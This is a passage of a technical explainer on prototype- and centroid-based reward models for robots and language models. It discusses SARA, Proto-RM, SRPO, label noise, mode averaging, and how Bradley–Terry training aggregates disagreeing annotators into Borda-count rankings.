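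CORE also differs from XIRL and GORDON in using its prototype as an extra input to a policy that learns by imitating demonstrations, rather than as a reward. The robot therefore isn't directly rewarded for approaching a bad average, though a bad input can still hurt its performance. Replacing the prototype with a random vector lowered the success rate on the nine tasks to 46.8%, below the 64.2% that the same policy reached without CORE.

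### How SARA turns all preferred trajectories into one vector

SARA, the method of Rajaram and colleagues, splits each compared pair, putting the preferred trajectory in one set and the non-preferred trajectory in another. If the annotator called a pair a tie, both trajectories go into both sets.

The method then uses two transformers, which are networks that learn how much each item in a collection should draw on the others. The first transformer processes one trajectory at a time and averages over its time steps to produce one vector per trajectory. SARA then randomly splits the preferred trajectories into two subsets and does the same with the non-preferred ones. The second transformer combines all the vectors in a subset into one vector of 16 numbers.

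This gives two preferred vectors, $z_p^1$ and $z_p^2$, and two non-preferred vectors, $z_n^1$ and $z_n^2$. Training pulls vectors of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart. For $z_p^1$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(z_p^1,z_p^2)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(z_p^1,z_p^2)/\tau}+e^{\cos(z_p^1,z_n^1)/\tau}+e^{\cos(z_p^1,z_n^2)/\tau}},$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity and $\tau=0.1$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The other three vectors have corresponding losses. SARA draws new random subsets in every pass through the data, so the network can't succeed by memorizing which trajectories belong together. It has to find patterns that turn up in almost any large sample of preferred trajectories.

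After training, SARA feeds the entire preferred set through both transformers once to produce a fixed vector $z_p^*$, which we call the preferred vector. To score a new trajectory at time $t$, SARA encodes the part up to $t$ as $z_t$ and gives the reward $r_t=\cos(z_t,z_p^*)$.

The preferred vector is still a single point, even though it isn't a plain average, and the reward is highest for whatever has the same direction.

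### How well SARA copes with wrong labels

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on D4RL, a public collection of recorded behavior from simulated robots. Their main results cover six datasets, four with one-legged or two-legged walking robots and two with an arm doing kitchen chores. For each dataset, people had compared 100 or 500 pairs of short trajectories according to given criteria. The researchers flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the preference labels at random but left ties unchanged. They then trained a policy on the recorded data, using SARA's rewards in place of the real ones, and repeated the experiment with eight random seeds.

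The main comparison was with the Preference Transformer, a reward model that also uses a transformer but learns through the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the published scores averaged over the six datasets. A score of 100 roughly matches an expert policy.

| Flipped labels | Preference Transformer | SARA | Datasets where SARA scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.8 | 77.8 | 3 of 6 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 78.0 | 3 of 6 |
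| 20% | 67.0 | 77.7 | 5 of 6 |
| 40% | 61.2 | 70.7 | 5 of 6 |

SARA and the Preference Transformer perform about equally well when few labels are wrong, and SARA's advantage appears between 10% and 20% wrong labels. The largest gap was on a one-legged robot with 20% of labels flipped, where SARA scored 82.9 and the Preference Transformer 49.8. The fall of up to 73% among rival methods was in DPPO, which trains the policy without a separate reward model.

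SARA scored lower than the Preference Transformer in eight of the 24 comparisons. Three of these were on a walking dataset with many expert trajectories, where both methods scored between 108 and 110 and the differences hardly matter. Three more were on the harder kitchen dataset, including the one with 40% flipped labels, where SARA scored 42.7 and the Preference Transformer 49.5. The largest gap was on a one-legged robot dataset with unaltered labels and many expert trajectories, where SARA scored 80.5 and the Preference Transformer 89.6. Rajaram and colleagues accept that Bradley–Terry models do well when the data are good and recommend SARA for less reliable labelers.

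Their statistical test supports an overall advantage ($p=0.0065$), but it treats the 24 comparisons as independent even though they come from only six datasets. Scores also varied widely within and between training runs. I would not be surprised if the number of wins differed on new datasets, but the advantage at 20% is large enough to take seriously.

They also measured how well each method's rewards correlated with the simulator's own. On one walking dataset with unaltered labels, the correlation was 0.73 for SARA and 0.34 for the Preference Transformer. A better correlation doesn't guarantee a better policy, though. In SARA's biggest loss, its correlation was 0.55, while the winning Preference Transformer's was $-0.09$.

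To test whether encoding whole sets matters, Rajaram and colleagues built a version of SARA that compares individual trajectories. SARA scored higher in nine of 12 comparisons, by up to 19 points, and the three exceptions were all on datasets with many expert trajectories. However, this version also replaced the similarity reward with a Bradley–Terry reward model, so it changed two things at once. In a cleaner test, they kept SARA's reward but split each set into 16 small subsets instead of two large ones, and the score on one dataset fell from 84.7 to 76.8. This supports the idea that large sets help, although that dataset had no added label errors.

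### Would SARA treat a rare good behavior as a mistake?

A plausible reason SARA resists wrong labels is that a bad trajectory mislabeled as preferred is one item in a large set and shares little with the others. Rajaram and colleagues plotted the embeddings for one dataset in two dimensions and found a group of trajectories that people had preferred despite their low real reward. These lay far from the preferred vector, even though the network had no information about the real reward.

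The network distinguishes these trajectories by how little they resemble the majority. A rare but good behavior may resemble the majority just as little, so SARA may push it away too. This is an inference that no experiment has tested. Rajaram and colleagues used one preference criterion per task.

To illustrate the worry with a simplified case, suppose that 90% of the preferred trajectories point in one direction, the other 10% point at right angles to it, and the preferred vector is their plain average. The common behavior then has a similarity of 0.99 to the preferred vector, and the rare one has 0.11. These numbers are the same whether the 10% are unusual good trajectories or mislabeled bad ones.

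SARA also has the non-preferred set, which this calculation leaves out. Suppose half of all trajectories are bad, annotators choose at random between two good or two bad ones, and 20% of the labels are flipped. Each good trajectory then has a 65% chance of being in the preferred set, however rare its type, and each bad one has a 35% chance. A network could use this difference to learn that the rare type is good. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that the first transformer gives less weight to parts of mislabeled trajectories that resemble the non-preferred set, which would not reduce the weight given to a rare good behavior.

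But the trajectories in their picture were outliers from both sets, far from the preferred vector and the non-preferred one, which is where one would expect an unusual good behavior to land. This is only suggestive, because the method used for the picture, t-SNE, shows which points are neighbors better than it shows long distances. The researchers propose deleting such outliers before training a robot by imitation. If some of them are rare good behaviors, the robot would never see those behaviors.

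The loss doesn't protect rare behaviors either. It compares subsets, and two large random subsets contain about the same share of any rare type, so their vectors can match perfectly even if the second transformer ignores that type. Splitting the data into many small subsets should make each trajectory count for more, but doing so lowered SARA's score. A method may not be able to fully ignore odd mistakes and still learn from odd good examples unless something else tells them apart.

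The best reason for optimism is that the network may learn an embedding that captures what all good behaviors share. If both routes around an obstacle reach the target and bad ones don't, reaching the target best separates the two sets, and both routes could end up near the preferred vector. In one of SARA's additional experiments, the network also picked up a difference in style. A simulated arm could reach targets by turning in either direction, and the preferred examples all turned counterclockwise. When the researchers added SARA's reward to the ordinary task reward, the arm turned counterclockwise even toward a new target for which clockwise was shorter. The annotator wanted only one direction, so the experiment can't show how SARA treats a second acceptable one.

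### Random mistakes are a favorable test

SARA's experiments flipped labels at random, so the errors had no pattern that a network could learn as a preference. Real errors often have one. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested errors that depended on the behavior, such as errors that were more likely when two trajectories were similar. A leading method for filtering out random errors did much worse than usual in some of these settings, and worse than methods with no filter in most. But on one walking task, it handled errors linked to the force in the joints better than random ones. The paper didn't test SARA, but its results are a reason not to assume that SARA's resistance to random flips extends to errors with a pattern.

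Label errors that follow a pattern also look more like real preferences. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), a study of language models, flipped labels so that shorter answers won. When 20% or more were flipped, a method designed to model label errors did worse than ordinary preference training, while the study's new method degraded slowly. That slow degradation counts as robustness if the flips are mistakes. But people who want short answers could produce the same labels, and a method that resists the flips would also override their preference.

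Sometimes a single prototype is the aim. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which deals with image generators, groups wrong labels with minority preferences and tries to correct for both by favoring what the general public wants. This may be reasonable for a product with one default style, but it is a poor fit when several behaviors are equally acceptable and one is rare by accident.

Information about the annotators can help separate the cases. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to remove errors while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the correct labels better than traditional ways of combining annotations. SARA lacks this information because it keeps only the two sets of trajectories.

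### An experiment to settle the question

The simulated arm would be a good place to start. The target would be directly opposite the arm's starting position, so that turning clockwise and turning counterclockwise are equally good. The experiment would compare two preferred sets of 100 trajectories. In the first, 90 trajectories reach the target by turning counterclockwise and 10 reach it by turning clockwise. In the second, 10 failures mislabeled as preferred replace the 10 clockwise successes. These failures should differ from the majority about as much as the clockwise successes do, so that the comparison is fair. Both versions would use the same non-preferred set, made up of failures.

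After training, measure SARA's reward on new trajectories of each type. The two explanations predict different results.

| New trajectory | If similarity to the majority decides | If the network learns what good behavior shares |
|---|---|---|
| Counterclockwise, reaches the target | High | High |
| Clockwise, reaches the target | Low | High |
| Misses the target | Low | Low |

The researchers should repeat this with the share of clockwise examples ranging from 50% down to 2%, and with some labels flipped at random. If the reward for clockwise successes falls as they become rarer, SARA achieves its robustness by under-rewarding them. A Bradley–Terry model trained on comparisons of the same trajectories would show whether the problem is specific to SARA. It would be best to check the rewards before training any policy, to rule out mode collapse as the cause.

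A second experiment could vary the preferences instead of the solutions. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a setup that could be adapted, and it uses D4RL, the collection already used in SARA's tests. Its simulated users judge trajectories by three features but weight them differently, and the experimenters alter 16% or 28% of the labels. One could give 90% of the users one set of weights and 10% another, then compare SARA's rewards with what each group wants.

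Rajaram and colleagues propose handling several criteria by training with separate categories, such as "preferred-fast", "preferred-slow" and "non-preferred". Each kind of good behavior would then have its own vector, so the rare kind would no longer have to resemble the common one. But somebody would have to sort the examples into categories first, and the reward would need a rule for choosing between the vectors. The researchers haven't tested this version.

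A simpler change that might also be worth trying is to have SARA reward distance from the non-preferred vector instead of closeness to the preferred one, so that a good behavior wouldn't have to look like the majority. On one dataset this worked almost as well, scoring 83.9 compared with 84.7. However, the change doesn't help if training has pushed the two vectors in exactly opposite directions, because both rewards then rank behaviors identically.

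### Reward centroids are something else

The term "reward centroid" also appears in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program watches an expert and infers what reward the expert is pursuing. Many reward functions can explain the same behavior. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) average these reward functions rather than the expert's behaviors, within limits that keep the average finite.

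In the pillar problem, suppose that always passing on the left is the best policy under each of two reward functions. A policy's expected total reward under the average of the two functions is the average of its expected totals under each, so passing on the left is still best under that average. The reward functions that explain an expert's optimal behavior therefore form a convex set, even when the good behaviors don't.

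For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the average reduces to a very simple reward after rescaling. In states the expert visits, it gives 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action. For an expert who varies, one version gives each action $a$ in state $s$ the reward

$$r(s,a)=\log\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\pi_E(a'\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_E(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the expert chooses that action. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy that is optimal for the averaged reward is also optimal for the expert's true reward in the same environment, provided that their assumption about how the expert chooses is correct.

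Suppose that an expert at the pillar goes right 70% of the time, left 29.9% of the time and straight ahead 0.1% of the time. The rewards are 0 for right, $-0.85$ for left and $-6.55$ for straight ahead, so the collision scores far below the other two. But going right still scores higher than going left, because this version assumes that the expert chooses better actions more often. If the expert goes right merely out of habit, that difference in reward doesn't reflect a preference.

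## Rewards with several prototypes

The obvious fix is to keep a separate prototype for each kind of good behavior. For the robot at the pillar, this means one prototype at $-1$ and another at $+1$. Each path then has two distances, one to each prototype, and the reward must combine them into a single score. With the wrong rule for combining them, many prototypes work no better than one.

### Mean, maximum and soft maximum

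Let $p_1,\dots,p_K$ be the prototypes and let $s_k(x)=-\lVert x-p_k\rVert^2$ be the closeness of behavior $x$ to prototype $k$. The reward could be the mean of these scores, their maximum, or a compromise known as the soft maximum or log-sum-exp:

$$S_T(x)=T\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(x)/T}\Big).$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much the more distant prototypes count. As $T$ approaches zero, the soft maximum becomes the maximum, and as $T$ grows it becomes the mean. The rules give these scores in the pillar example:

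| Rule | Safe path at $-1$ or $+1$ | Pillar at $0$ | Wider safe path at $1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $-2$ | $-1$ | $-3.25$ |
| Maximum | $0$ | $-1$ | $-0.25$ |
| Soft maximum, $T=0.5$ | $-0.35$ | $-1$ | $-0.60$ |
| Soft maximum, $T=2$ | $-1.13$ | $-1$ | $-1.54$ |

Averaging the squared distances to several prototypes ranks behaviors by their distance to the prototypes' centroid, just as averaging over examples does. A developer who finds both clusters and then averages the distances has therefore built a centroid reward again, with the same fault as the original.

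Taking the maximum does what we want and also removes the bias toward common behavior, because the left path scores 0 even if only three in ten examples went left.

The soft maximum works if the temperature is low enough. In this example, the pillar scores higher than the two safe paths once $T$ exceeds about 1.64. The Gaussian bumps discussed earlier have the same limit, because the soft maximum is the logarithm of their average, with $T=2w^2$. If the prototypes are at $-d$ and $+d$, the limit is $1.64\,d^2$, so a suitable temperature depends on the distances in the embedding.

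Developers may still prefer the soft maximum because it makes training easier. Under the maximum, each example adjusts only its nearest prototype, so a prototype that starts in a bad place may never be nearest to any example and never move. The soft maximum lets each example adjust every prototype to some degree. It can also weight prototypes by their number of examples. With $T=0.5$ and weights of 70% and 30%, the right path leads the left by 0.42 points, compared with 1.6 under the single centroid, and the lead barely changes if the two paths are farther apart.

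### Infinite mixture prototypes

Researchers in image recognition encountered this problem before those in reward modeling did. A prototypical network can learn to recognize a handwritten letter from one average of its examples, but a single average represents a whole alphabet poorly because the letters look so different. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (Allen, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2019) uses the data to determine how many prototypes each category gets.

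Their method starts with one prototype per category, the usual average of its examples. It then goes through the examples, and any example farther than a threshold $\lambda$ from every prototype of its category becomes a new prototype. It divides each example among the prototypes, giving closer ones a larger share, and moves each prototype to the average of the examples weighted by those shares. A new image gets the category of the nearest prototype, which is the maximum rule. The training loss also uses only the nearest prototype in each category, because a loss over all of them would penalize a category for having separate clusters.

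The task was to tell ten alphabets apart after seeing ten characters from each. One prototype per alphabet gave 65.2% accuracy, and infinite mixture prototypes gave 92.0%. On photographs of everyday categories, accuracy rose only from 66.1% to 68.1%, and about half of that gain came from learning how wide the clusters are. Extra prototypes therefore help a lot when a category has several clusters, but not much otherwise.

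Another experiment by Allen and colleagues suggests that a learned embedding may not merge all good behaviors into one point. They trained on 40% of the characters in each alphabet and tested on the rest. The network with one prototype per alphabet was right 92.4% of the time on familiar characters but only 77.7% on unfamiliar ones from the same alphabets. It had learned to merge the clusters it saw, but this didn't carry over fully to new ones. With infinite mixture prototypes, accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 94.9%.

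The threshold comes from a statistical model of clusters:

$$\lambda = 2\sigma\log\frac{(1+\rho/\sigma)^{d/2}}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the spread within a cluster, $\rho$ the spread between cluster centers, and $d$ is the number of coordinates. The developer chooses $\alpha$, and a smaller value gives a higher threshold and fewer prototypes. (Allen and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as do Zhang and colleagues in their description of Proto-RM. With their settings, that would make $\lambda$ negative and turn every example into a prototype.)

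In a large embedding, $\alpha$ has little effect. With $\sigma=\rho=5$ and 4,096 coordinates, as in LLaMA 7B, the threshold is about 14,200, and making $\alpha$ ten times smaller raises it by only 23. So the number of prototypes depends almost entirely on the two measures of spread, $\sigma$ and $\rho$.

### How Proto-RM works

Proto-RM brought this method to language reward models in 2024. It keeps one set of prototypes for chosen answers and another for rejected answers. It initializes each prototype by averaging two randomly selected prompt-answer pairs with the same label, padding shorter texts with zeros so that the embeddings line up.

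Proto-RM doesn't use closeness to a prototype as the reward. Instead, it replaces the answer's embedding $e$ with a weighted average of prototypes, in which nearer prototypes count for more:

$$e'=\sum_{k}P_k\,p_k,\qquad P_k=\frac{e^{-\lVert e-p_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert e-p_j\rVert^2}}.$$

A final linear layer turns $e'$ into a score, and the model learns from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model as usual. During training, it uses either the chosen or the rejected prototypes, depending on the answer's label. For an unlabeled answer, it uses whichever kind is more common among the nearby prototypes.

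Because the last layer is linear, the score equals $\sum_k P_k v_k$, where $v_k$ is the score the layer gives to prototype $k$ itself. This is again an average, but its weights change from answer to answer. If both good paths past the pillar have prototypes with a score of 1, a path into the pillar gets a weight of one half on each and also scores 1. It therefore scores the same as the good paths, whereas a centroid reward would score it higher. The weights always add up to 1, so even a path far from every chosen prototype would score 1.

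Only the rejected prototypes can lower the score for crashing into the pillar. If annotators saw crashes and rejected them, a rejected prototype will lie near the pillar, and the model will score the pillar using rejected prototypes. If annotators never rejected a crash, the chosen prototypes won't lower its score.

This averaging may be rare in practice. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 100 and 110, the farther one gets a weight of 0.005%, so the model in effect moves the answer to its nearest prototype.

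A more serious problem is that each prototype represents prompts as well as answers. Several chosen prototypes might stand for different topics, such as recipes and relationship advice, rather than different good answers to the same question. A brief answer about necklaces and a detailed one could then still share a prototype.

Proto-RM uses the threshold $\lambda$ to add new prototypes, up to a fixed multiple of the initial number. When it computes $e'$, it leaves out the prototypes with the highest cosine similarity to others of their class, so near-duplicates have less influence on the average. This is a form of dropout, a common technique for reducing memorization of the training data, though ordinary dropout chooses what to leave out at random.

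### The diversity loss term

The last component is the diversity loss term mentioned earlier. Let $\bar D$ be the average distance between prototypes and $\tau$ the distance the developer wants. The training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{reward}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{div}},\qquad L_{\text{div}}=\log\big(1+|\bar D-\tau|\big),$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss and $\gamma$ sets how much spread matters. The logarithm makes the pull weaker when the average is far from its target. At a gap of 9, moving the average has a tenth of the effect it has close to $\tau$.

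The term constrains only the average distance between prototypes, so two prototypes can still coincide. Suppose there are three prototypes and the target is 2. An equilateral triangle with sides of length 2 has no penalty. Two prototypes at the same point and a third 3 units away have distances of 0, 3 and 3, which also average 2. With ten prototypes, nine can sit at one point if the tenth is $5\tau$ away. If the average covers both classes, the distance between chosen and rejected prototypes could satisfy the target even when all the chosen ones coincide.

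Penalizing the smallest distance between two prototypes of the same class would prevent this. But it would also force prototypes apart when there is only one kind of good answer, so it works only if the number of prototypes is about right.

### Proto-RM's results

Zhang and colleagues compared Proto-RM with an ordinary reward model built on the same language model, GPT-J, using answers to questions (WebGPT), responses to instructions (Pairwise), and summaries of Reddit posts (Summarize). The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model scored the preferred response higher.

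| Training data used | WebGPT: ordinary / Proto-RM | Pairwise: ordinary / Proto-RM | Summarize: ordinary / Proto-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57.5 / 58.9 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 65.4 / 67.7 |
| 10% | 58.9 / 59.3 | 99.1 / 99.7 | 66.5 / 67.8 |
| 20% | 58.4 / 60.6 | 99.5 / 99.8 | 67.5 / 68.7 |

Proto-RM was more accurate in all nine comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. With 20% of the data, it roughly matched the ordinary model trained on all of it, which scored 60.2%, 99.9% and 68.9%. This is a smaller gain than a fivefold reduction in data suggests, because the ordinary model trained on 20% was already within 1.8 points of its full-data accuracy on every dataset. Training and testing took about 28% longer with prototypes.

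The researchers also trained GPT-J with each reward model and asked five people to rate the resulting summaries out of 10. Each person's average rating was 0.14 to 0.36 points higher for the version trained with Proto-RM.

None of this tests whether different acceptable answers all keep high scores. Pairwise accuracy measures only how often the model ranks two answers as the annotator did, and the dataset records one winner even when both answers are good. A direct test would use prompts that each have two very different acceptable answers and one bad answer, and count how often the model scores both acceptable answers above the bad one.

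The ablations, which change one component at a time, don't isolate the effect of having several prototypes. Accuracy was higher when the number of prototypes grew during training than when it was fixed at two or three times the default. Dropping similar prototypes worked slightly better than dropping random ones, and both worked better than no dropout. But no ablation used a single prototype per class or removed the diversity loss term. The gains could therefore come from the replacement step, which smooths the embeddings and may limit overfitting.

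### Rewards from the nearest success

Robotics has better evidence. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, trained a robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions. In each round, the robot attempts a task several times, and the simulator reports which attempts succeeded. A video model turns each attempt into an embedding. A clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, then groups the successful attempts by finding dense regions, so the developer doesn't have to set the number of clusters. A success earns a reward of 1. A failure earns partial credit, up to 0.8, depending on its distance to the nearest cluster center:

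$$d_i=\min_j\lVert h_i-c_j\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of attempt $i$ and $c_j$ is the center of cluster $j$. This is the maximum rule. CORE also clusters successes but then averages the centers, whereas SRPO keeps them separate.

Fei and colleagues use several prototypes because a robot can often put object A down before B or B before A, and a failed attempt should count as progress if it comes close to either order. DBSCAN treats isolated points as noise, so a very rare strategy may get no prototype. That does less harm than it would in a pure prototype reward, because a rare success still earns the full reward of 1.

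On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the success rate rose from 48.9% after one demonstration per task to 99.2%. Most of that rise can't be due to the prototypes, because three methods that reward only success reached 96.9% to 98.0%, two of them with additional camera views. A more informative ablation measured the distance to the single nearest success instead of the nearest center. Training went equally well at first but fell behind later, as successes became more numerous and varied. The researchers explain that one successful attempt can include a clumsy detour, which makes a failure with the same detour look better than it is, while a center averages such accidents out.

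That ablation covered only one of the four groups of tasks and didn't compare separate centers with one overall centroid. So it supports averaging within a strategy, but it doesn't measure how much harm averaging across strategies would have done.

Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, propose to skip the clustering. Their reward compares the final camera image of an attempt with a bank of final images from successful demonstrations. If $z$ is the new embedding and $\mathcal N_k(z)$ the set of its $k$ nearest neighbors in the bank, then

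$$d(z)=\frac1k\sum_{u\in\mathcal N_k(z)}\lVert z-u\rVert^2,\qquad r(z)=e^{-d(z)/\tau}.$$

Here $\tau$ sets how fast the reward falls with distance. The bank is meant to hold several valid outcomes, such as different final positions of an object, without forcing them into one prototype.

Whether it does so depends on $k$. With $k=1$, this is the maximum rule. If $k$ equals the size of the bank, it is the mean, and the centroid's fault returns. Suppose the bank holds ten good paths past the pillar, seven on the right and three on the left. The average squared distances, where lower is better, are:

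| $k$ | Right path | Left path | Pillar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1 |

At $k=5$, the left path already looks worse than a crash, because two of its five nearest neighbors are on the other side. To be safe, $k$ should be no larger than the number of examples of the rarest good behavior, but developers usually don't know that number.

Schaffer and colleagues have published only a design. Before any training with this reward, their robot put a cube into a container in 28 of 50 attempts, which is the only measured result they report. They plan to compare a single reference with a bank of references, which would be useful here.

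### Several reference answers in language

A similar approach for language models rewards an answer for resembling good reference answers. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts how many of an answer's words and short phrases also occur in the references. Each prompt has its own references, so unlike Proto-RM's prototypes, they are alternative answers to the same question.

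On 889 pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five references agreed with people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. A single reference from a strong model was enough for more than 72% agreement, so the other four added at most about two points. The quality of the reference mattered more, since agreement fell to 60.9% with one reference from a very small model, which is worse than always picking the longer answer.

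When Chang and colleagues trained a model with BLEU as the reward, five references gave better results than most single references. A single reference did no visible harm on creative tasks, where one would expect it to hurt most. The model scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the same training with a reward model. However, this benchmark rates one answer per prompt, so a model that had lost every style but one could still score well.

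BLEU matches each phrase in an answer against all the references, rather than comparing the whole answer with the nearest one. Suppose one reference argues for the gold necklace and another for the silver. If an answer copied the first half of one and the second half of the other, nearly every phrase would match but the answer would contradict itself, which is another form of mode averaging. Computing BLEU against each reference separately and taking the highest score would avoid this.

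### Choosing the number of prototypes

With too few prototypes, at least one has to cover two kinds of good behavior, which brings back mode averaging on a smaller scale. A few extra prototypes inside a good cluster are harmless under the maximum rule, but extra prototypes become harmful if they fit mislabeled examples.

Suppose 95 of 100 examples labeled good pass the pillar at $+1$, and five mislabeled ones end up in a ditch at $+4$. A single centroid lies at $1.15$, so the safe path scores $-0.02$ and the ditch $-8.12$. With one prototype per cluster and the maximum rule, both score 0, the highest possible reward. The maximum rule gives a small cluster the same top score as a large one, whether the small cluster contains a rare good behavior or a rare mistake.

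The extreme case is one prototype per example, which is nearest-neighbor classification. Allen and colleagues found that it worked as well as their method on alphabets, with 92.4% accuracy. On the photographs, it reached only 59.4%, below their method (68.1%) and a single prototype per category (66.1%).

Discounting small clusters, as CORE does, would remove the ditch, but it would also remove good behaviors that are equally rare. Allen and colleagues tried clustering methods that favor clusters with many members, and accuracy fell by 5 to 10 points, mainly because of this preference.

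If a task has only one right answer, a single prototype may be the better choice. In *Silence the Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained language models on math problems without checking the answers. The model solved each problem eight times, and each solution was rewarded for its closeness to a centroid of the eight. To find the centroid, the method computed the average, gave less weight to solutions far from it, and repeated this five times. On grade-school problems, the largest model reached 82.3% accuracy with this centroid and 77.9% with a plain average. Sorting the solutions into two clusters, one meant for good solutions and one for bad, gave 79.2%.

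This works because correct solutions resemble each other. Among 1,000 solutions to one problem, the incorrect ones lay about four times as far from the centroid as the correct ones. The same reweighting would be a poor choice at the pillar. With seven paths on the right and three on the left, one round of reweighting moves the centroid from $0.4$ to $0.998$ (leaving out a step that scales embeddings to length 1), so the left path counts as an error. With five on each side, all paths are equally far from the centroid, which stays on the pillar.

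Developers often choose such settings by accuracy on held-out comparisons, but this is a poor measure of how well the reward model handles rare behaviors. If a good behavior appears in 2% of the comparisons, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by only two percentage points, about as much as Proto-RM's largest gains.

A better check before accepting a new prototype is to count how many nearby behaviors annotators preferred and how many they rejected. Under the assumptions used earlier for SARA, a good behavior lands in the preferred set 65% of the time. It would fail to get a majority only about 4% of the time with 40 examples nearby, but 29% of the time with eight, so very rare behaviors need more labels. The check also fails if most annotators share a mistake, such as preferring a confident wrong answer, because most of the nearby labels will then be favorable.

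## What one reward model learns when people disagree

Most chatbot reward models don't use prototypes, and they can give high scores to more than one kind of behavior. A single score function can have two peaks, as in Bıyık's example of the turning car. For the robot at the pillar, $r(x)=-4(x^2-1)^2$ gives both safe paths 0 and the pillar $-4$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores fit an annotator who picks at random between left and right and prefers either to the pillar 98% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as restricted to preferences with one peak, which is wrong if it means that only one kind of behavior can score well.

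A reward model can in principle learn that one annotator accepts several behaviors, as long as the network's embedding can support a function that scores them all highly. But an ordinary reward model can't give the same behavior two scores, which matters when annotators want different things and the model has no information about who made which choice. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes standard methods as averaging over such differences. Unlike averaging over behaviors, averaging over people doesn't always favor the middle.

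### Two groups and a compromise

Suppose half the annotators want detail and half want brevity. The first group scores a detailed answer A at $+2$ and a brief answer B at $-2$, and the second group does the reverse. Both groups score an intermediate answer C at 1.5, and everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model.

People who want detail pick C over A with probability $\sigma(1.5-2)$, or 38%. People who want brevity pick C over A with probability $\sigma(1.5+2)$, or 97%. Together, they pick C in 67% of the comparisons. C also beats B 67% of the time, and A and B split their comparisons evenly. The fitted reward model therefore ranks C first, 0.73 points ahead of both A and B.

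If both groups instead score C at $-1.5$, it wins only 33% of its comparisons and ranks last. Averaging over people favors the compromise only when both groups score it above 0, which is halfway between each group's favorite and the answer it dislikes. A centroid reward, by contrast, can favor a middle answer that everyone hates.

C's lead also depends on people being a little inconsistent. If everyone always picked the answer they scored higher, all three answers would win half their comparisons, whether C's score was 1.5 or $-1.5$. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows how much this can matter in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one example, changing only how random people's choices are reverses the ranking of two answers. In another, DPO ranks medium-length summaries highest, though no group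 strongly favors them.

Even when C is a good compromise, the model predicts individual choices badly. It gives A and B a 50% chance each when they are compared, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, per comparison. A model given the person's group could predict the choice with 98% confidence, for an average loss of 0.09 nats. The pooled choices don't reveal the problem, because one score per answer reproduces all three win rates exactly.

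If the groups are unequal, the majority's favorite can overtake the compromise. The table assumes that annotators compare all three pairs equally often.

| Both groups' score for C | C's win rate with equal groups | Share wanting detail at which A ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | Above 84% |
| 0.5 | 55% | Above 59% |
| −1.5 | 33% | Any majority |

A compromise can therefore still rank first when a large majority prefers something else, but only if it is well liked. These are only the reward model's rankings, and policy training can amplify a small lead in reward.

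### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count when judgments depend on "hidden context". Hidden context is anything that affects a judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is, which criterion they applied or whether they made a mistake. An answer's Borda count, a measure from voting theory, is the average probability that it beats the other answers.

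If the model predicts fewer wins for an answer than it actually gets, raising the answer's score improves the fit, so at the best fit every answer's predicted wins match its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score. The ranking stays the same if training also penalizes large scores in the usual way.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score. In practice, annotators compare whatever answers a language model happened to produce, so the ranking can depend on that selection. The following example, adapted from one of the paper's proofs, shows why. The first three rows show how much each group values three answers, and people always choose the answer they value more.

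| | Answer X | Answer Y | Answer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |

X has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks Y first, because Y beats Z 90% of the time. If annotators never compared Y with Z, the model would rank X first.

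The example also shows why annotators may have an incentive to lie. If the 60% who love X claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's win rate would fall to 35% and Z's would rise to 55%, so X would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which is a well-known weakness of the Borda count in elections.

The Borda count uses only how each person ranks the answers, not how strongly they prefer one to another. In another example, a college admissions chatbot learns from users, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need them.

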